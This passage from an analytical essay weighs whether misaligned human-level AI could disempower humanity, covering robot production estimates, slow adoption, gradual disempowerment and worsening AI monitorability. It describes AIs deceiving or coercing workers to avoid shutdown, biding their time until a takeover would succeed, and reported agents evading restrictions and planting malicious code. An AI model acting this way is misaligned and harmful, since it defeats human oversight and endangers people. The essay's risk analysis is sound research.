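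A small group of AIs might be able to survive without people much sooner. If everyone died but left behind some chips, solar panels and remotely operated robots, a few AIs might keep themselves going by salvaging parts, without a power grid or a working chip industry. If they could learn to make replacements before the old parts wore out, they might eventually rebuild. This would be very risky for AIs that already had millions of copies and a functioning economy, so it gives them little reason to kill everyone early. But dependence on people wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care whether it survived.

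The same dependence gives AIs a stronger reason to seek control. If power station workers can switch off an AI, it has a reason to make sure they don't. It might bargain with them, deceive them or force them to keep working. So the objection about physical limits is a good argument against early extinction, but a much weaker one against attempts to disempower people.

AI wouldn't need robots to benefit from that control. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a stage in which AI directs human manual workers, who could wear cameras and microphones and get constant instructions. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that this could double the average worker's output and that better-run companies could triple it. The number of manual workers might also double as AI replaced people in offices. Together, these changes could increase physical production about tenfold.

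They describe this as an economic development, and in itself it isn't a takeover. But it shows that AIs could run a productive economy while people did nearly all the physical work. Such a society could fit Karnofsky's description of defeat if people couldn't refuse the AIs' instructions. The workers would still have some power, since they could strike or sabotage the equipment. The AIs would need human guards or armed machines to stop them.

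### How quickly could robots make people unnecessary?

Human workers would lose much of that power if robots could replace them. Denain and Rivière estimate how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China when money is no obstacle, and two years or more in most Western countries. Humanoids also need precision gears for their joints, and the world's current supply would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year.

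If demand jumped at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Making 5 to 10 million a year is plausible, and more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. These figures assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out the effect of robots helping build more robots.

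Davidson and Hadshar focus on that feedback. They assume that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies, then estimate how long the robots would take to double in number. One of their methods starts from the cost of a robot:

1. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and did as much per hour as a very good worker, could do about six times as much, worth $240,000.
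2. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in about five months.
3. Rapid growth would also require new factories, which raises the cost and lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years.
4. Cheap AI labor would make robots less expensive to produce, bringing the estimate back down to about a year or less.

The value that US factories produce each year is about half the value of their buildings and equipment. By this separate calculation, factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy, using US government figures on what each industry buys from the others.

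Growth could then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. In the economy as a whole, costs have tended to halve after about three doublings of production. Suppose there are 10 million capable robots and the first doubling takes a year. Reaching a billion would take between six and seven doublings, or nearly seven years at a constant pace. If costs fell at the usual rate and robots multiplied faster as a result, it would take a little under four years. Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in days or weeks, but they base this on how fast animals such as fruit flies and rats reproduce, which is weak evidence of when factories could match that pace.

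These estimates assume that the hardest problem, building robots that can do all the necessary physical work, has already been solved. Anthropic's forecast that robots will take 40 years to become affordable for 10% of job tasks starts from the robots that exist now and assumes that prices fall as they have in the past. The two forecasts differ mainly over whether human-level AI would quickly produce much better robots. Ricón's point about trial and error is a reason to doubt that it would, since better robots need physical testing as well as clever designers. Davidson and Hadshar also call their work a rough research note, and at one point they give the initial doubling time as "a few years" instead of about one.

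Research bottlenecks could therefore delay self-sufficient AI by slowing the invention of capable robots, and then the construction of enough robots to replace people. They don't make either step impossible. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages of raw materials would stop the growth, because manufacturers have usually found substitutes or used materials more efficiently.

### How long would AIs have to hold on?

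The longer the delay, the more time people would have to regain control. Suppose AIs seized power while they still depended on human workers, and people had a 10% chance each year of overthrowing them. If the AIs needed five years to become self-sufficient, they would have about a 59% chance of staying in power that long. That chance would fall to about 35% if they needed ten years, and to less than 2% if they needed 40.

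The 10% is only an illustration, and the true figure could change over time. People might learn to resist, or the AIs might get better at preventing resistance. AIs in power could also put far more resources into robots than today's companies do. Still, the calculation shows that the objection about physical limits is strongest against AIs holding power permanently. Human-level AIs might be able to seize power with existing tools, but the longer they needed people to keep their machines running, the harder it would be to secure that power for good.

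## Would slower progress give people time to respond?

The last of the six premises is that people fail to stop misaligned AIs in time. An intelligence explosion would make that failure more likely, so evidence against an explosion is also evidence against this premise. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the danger comes from speed.

### What does speed add to the risk?

Ord warns that rapidly self-improving AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Each new model would also improve more on the last. If a developer releases a model every three months and progress becomes ten times faster, each release would contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. People would have little chance to learn from the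 harm caused by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrive.

Faster progress would also widen leads. If two rival companies were both moving ten times as fast as today, the one six months behind would be missing what now takes five years to achieve. Chan and colleagues point out that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

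Defenses could also fall behind threats. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defense in computer security might both move at the speed of AI. But defense against disease could be slower. Even if AI designs viruses and vaccines equally quickly, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Most of this improves without an intelligence explosion. Each new AI model is a smaller step up from the last, and a developer with a six-month lead doesn't pull further ahead. Vaccine makers also have longer to prepare for new threats, though slower AI progress wouldn't slow the spread of a virus once it was released.

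Some dangers depend more on who does AI research than on how fast it goes. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find problems. Ord adds that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later model. Both could happen without any acceleration in progress if AI took over the research. Companies would still have a reason to automate, because AI researchers may be cheaper than human ones. Research bottlenecks would then give people more time to respond, but people might understand the systems less well by the end of that time.

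### The optimistic case

Thorstad's hurdle about sole dominance depends on slower progress giving rivals and society more time to respond. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop a more detailed version of this optimism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control.

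Their main reason is that organizations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 ways institutions use predictions about individuals to make decisions, such as estimating whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Caution is often justified. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Adoption can be slow even when a technology works well. Electricity did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers to benefit from it.

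Narayanan and Kapoor also expect small failures to expose bad systems before those systems become dangerous. Suppose a robot told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with something important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it by auditing systems, restricting what they can access, and building in automatic shutoffs.

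Rivalry between AI projects provides another safeguard. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 Knight Columbia follow-up by the same two writers, says that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best. If that continues, no project gets far ahead, and defenders can use much the same tools as attackers. Software for finding security flaws is an encouraging precedent. Automated tools that anyone can download have for years searched for flaws on a scale that people can't match. They became a standard part of defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

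This optimism doesn't depend on research bottlenecks. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument about slow adoption would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because both benefits and risks come mainly from how people use AI. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could therefore still hope for slow adoption. It would also be consistent to rule out an explosion and worry that companies will adopt human-level AI too quickly.

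### Is adoption really slow?

Data on the whole economy so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that advanced AI will spread slowly. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of work hours. Their 2026 essay notes that economic growth is still about average and that US unemployment is below 5%. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both this view and the claim that people can stay safe by controlling AI without aligning it.

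AI companies are the most worrying exception to slow adoption. At Anthropic, for example, AI already writes most of the approved code. A misaligned AI could do more lasting damage at an AI company than in a hospital, because it could tamper with later models. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts doesn't protect against this.

An AI can break into people's computers even if they haven't adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their 2026 essay that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organizational change. They are discussing people who misuse AI, but the point applies equally to AI that acts without permission. They also leave military AI out of their 2025 analysis, although armed forces might give AI the most dangerous equipment.

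Small failures can reveal problems in clumsy systems, but they are a poor way to detect a system that deceptively behaves well until it has enough power to achieve its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem. They expect AI to help detect it, and they note that developers have an advantage over the model because they can examine its internal workings.

Their comparison of two industries suggests that markets would reward caution when harms are easy to trace. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its license and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. After a crash, everyone can see whose car was responsible. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and neither competition nor regulators did enough about them. An AI that visibly breaks things is like a self-driving car, but if an AI does excellent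 work while quietly gaining influence, the situation is more like social media, and its owner would have little commercial reason to replace it.

### Would rivals and warnings be enough?

Karnofsky replied on Cold Takes that rivalry offers little protection if the rivals' AIs join together against people. For example, if five companies have equally large fleets of AIs and one fleet rebels, people still have four-fifths of the AIs on their side as long as the other fleets stay loyal. If those fleets sympathize with the rebels, people can shut them down, but then they lose the help they were counting on.

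His reply depends on the premise about coordination, which still lacks evidence for models from different companies. Thorstad's hurdle therefore remains in a modified form. Defenders of the argument from human-level AI have to show that a coalition would form and be stronger than the AIs that stayed loyal, though not that one system would dominate.

If research bottlenecks keep competitors close together, one project is less likely to dominate, but each is less able to slow down without falling behind. A company with a six-month lead can spend several months on safety and still be ahead, but a company with a one-month lead can't. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competing companies in meatpacking, steamboats and aviation also neglected safety, until regulation made them bear the costs of accidents. That works well when early accidents are survivable and regulators act on them.

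Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but he doubts that people could always stop the danger in time. In civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to open fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. The earlier calculation about when an AI would attempt a takeover shows why. Suppose misaligned AIs will act only if their chance of success is above 20%, and that chance starts at 4% and rises by two percentage points a year. The AIs would grow steadily more powerful for eight years without visibly resisting, and then they would all act.

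Real AIs would probably be less disciplined. They would have different goals and misjudge their chances, so some would act too early and reveal the danger. Slower progress gives them more time to make such mistakes while they are still too weak to succeed.

People had several warnings in 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that used an old wiki site to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have responded to the Hugging Face incident with inquiries, according to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

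But people disagree about what the warnings mean. Kapoor and Narayanan say the AI safety community mostly sees a crisis for alignment, and they present their own view as a middle ground between that community and computer security specialists. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned" because those words draw attention away from the company's design choices and management. These diagnoses are partly compatible, since a company can be at fault for running misaligned agents with too few safeguards. But they suggest different remedies, and finding out who was to blame may not make the next generation of models any safer.

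### Could people lose control without a revolt?

So far, this section has assumed that AIs would at some point turn against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control without a coordinated attempt to take power or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

They start by arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people earn money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep some public support. Cultures depend on people too,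 because beliefs that ruin the communities holding them tend to disappear along with those communities.

Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could end this dependence if it became more competitive than people in nearly every role:

- In the economy, companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that let AI decide. As wages fell, people would have less influence as consumers and less to gain by striking.
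- In culture, AI would produce more of what people read and watch, and would become many people's adviser, therapist or romantic partner. Ideas could then spread because they suited AI systems, even if they harmed people.
- In government, a state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to represent its citizens. AI could also help it influence what they believe.

Losses in one area would make the others harder to defend. For example, voters might want laws to protect human jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of their profits on changing voters' minds.

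In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but have less and less say in what happens. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. Under the definition used here, the milder version counts as disempowerment only if people can't reverse it.

The argument needs fewer of the six premises than a takeover does:

| Premise | Takeover by human-level AIs | Gradual disempowerment |
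|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI matches a skilled remote worker | AI outcompetes people in nearly every role |
| Numbers | Very many copies run at once | Enough copies run to replace most workers |
| Motive | Many copies are misaligned and seek power | Not needed |
| Coordination | Those copies act together | Not needed |
| Power | Together they could disempower humanity | Not needed, because people hand over control |
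| Response | People fail to stop them in time | People fail to stop or reverse the change |

The argument no longer needs the premises about motive and coordination, which are two of the most disputed, but it relies more heavily on those about capability and response. It requires that people lose nearly all their economic value and then fail, over many years, to respond effectively.

The objection about physical limits is strong against gradual disempowerment, because as long as robots are too expensive for most manual work, people will earn wages from that work and be able to strike. The objections about diminishing returns and scarce compute matter less, since gradual disempowerment doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

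### Would people let it happen?

If AI systems did what people wanted, people could ask them for help in keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual AIs isn't enough, because competition would displace anyone who refused to hand over control. That is convincing for a single company, but less so for a government, which can impose the same rule on every company in the country. Governments would have trouble only if they feared falling behind countries without such a rule.

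Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He argues that the account treats technology as the main force driving society and considers only feedback that makes matters worse. It describes a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but real people organize and act on what they expect to happen. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could cause major upheaval before AI is able to take control.

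This makes a smooth, unopposed decline much less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself expects many possible futures, including reversals and sudden shifts. Timing would matter a great deal, because workers have the most bargaining power while employers still need them. That is also when the harm is smallest and the benefits of AI are easiest to see. By the time most people felt the loss, a strike might have very little effect on employers.

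Others doubt that the result would be an existential catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor consider inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy extremely serious risks, but think they are unlikely to be existential. Karnofsky thinks civilization is robust because it survived world wars and drastic changes in values over the past century without seeming to come close to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues respond that past societies always depended on people, however badly they treated them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Past survival is therefore weaker evidence about a society that could run without people.

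The main disagreement is about whether people would still have valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect workers to move into tasks that machines can't yet do, as they did after earlier waves of automation, and especially into controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI could replace human thinking in general. Human-level AI, as defined here, could supervise other AIs about as well as a skilled person, so people would keep the supervising jobs mainly where laws or customers required a human. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a serious possibility after human-level AI, but it depends on political choices that people would have years to make.

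### Are people using the time well?

More time reduces the risk only if people use it well. One important test is whether they are getting better at overseeing AI. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In May 2026, AISI warned that such oversight was likely to get harder unless someone intervened, and it then tracked the problem in its pre-release tests of leading models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behavior were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

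This counts against the hope that better AI will automatically make oversight easier. Developers could still change how they train models or find other ways to monitor them, so oversight need not fail. But slower progress might not help much by itself. If oversight gets harder because models become more capable, slower progress would make oversight worsen more slowly. People would gain only if they used the extra years to improve oversight faster than advances in capability weakened it.

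Companies use their newest AI systems internally before releasing them, so AI could take over most AI research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. Some companies voluntarily publish figures, but these are incomplete and hard to compare.

Kapoor and Narayanan, who are much less worried about AI, are also disappointed with the US government. They write in their 2026 essay that it has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame a policymaking process with too many veto points and procedures. Lack of interest doesn't seem to be the problem, since state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone and passed dozens.

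Their own plan depends on government working better than it does now. They oppose strict limits on who can have advanced AI because they think such limits would delay its spread by only a few months and require ever more intrusive enforcement. They would rather make society more resilient, for example by protecting hospitals and power grids from cyberattack and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defenses would also help against misaligned AI, but many agencies, companies and local institutions would have to act, which would take money and years of work.

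Slower progress makes it more realistic for governments to make rules after they see what goes wrong. Regulators did this after the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, by introducing new automatic limits on trading. Chan and colleagues argue that responding this way would take too long in an intelligence explosion, so governments would need to have measures ready in advance.

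### Does a later danger justify waiting?

Thorstad's hurdle about urgency is a reason to leave a distant danger to later generations. He reasons the same way about windfall clauses, which would make AI companies share profits above a certain level. He thinks these clauses are among the most important policies in the world if runaway growth is coming, but that they matter less urgently if AI develops more slowly.

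Whether waiting makes sense depends on both when the danger arrives and how long preparation takes. Suppose a country needs five years to pass laws, train auditors and secure its computer systems. For each period, the table shows the country's chance of being ready in time if the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in that period.

| When the danger arrives | Start now | Start in five years |
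|---|---|---|
| Within the next 10 years | 50% | 0% |
| Within the next 20 years | 75% | 50% |
| Between 40 and 60 years from now | 100% | 100% |

Thorstad's argument works in the last row, where waiting does no harm and later preparations would probably be better, but it fails in the first two. Given how many whole freelance projects AI can already complete, it would be hard to justify confidence that human-level AI is 40 years away. If it arrives within ten years, most of the later generation Thorstad has in mind are already adults.

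Human-level AI could arrive soon even if the research-bottleneck objections are right, so the objections give little reason to postpone action. Someone who wants to wait needs a separate reason to think human-level AI is far away, such as an early shortage of electricity or a long struggle to give AI better judgment.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason for restraint. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could reveal whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 before further measurements settled the question. AI Futures argues that risks shouldn't get lower priority just because they are speculative. The asteroid example is a good argument for doing research early, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably agree, since they want governments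 to make reducing uncertainty a priority.

The case for waiting is stronger when it comes to drastic restrictions. A ban on releasing powerful models would take useful tools away from many people who had done nothing wrong, and it might turn out to be unnecessary. Reporting rules, independent audits and better computer security would be much less burdensome, and they would be useful even if misalignment proved easy to fix. They are also less likely than research on today's models to become obsolete, which was Thorstad's other worry about acting early. Uncertainty about when human-level AI will arrive is therefore a reason to demand stronger evidence before imposing drastic restrictions, but a poor reason to delay the less burdensome measures.
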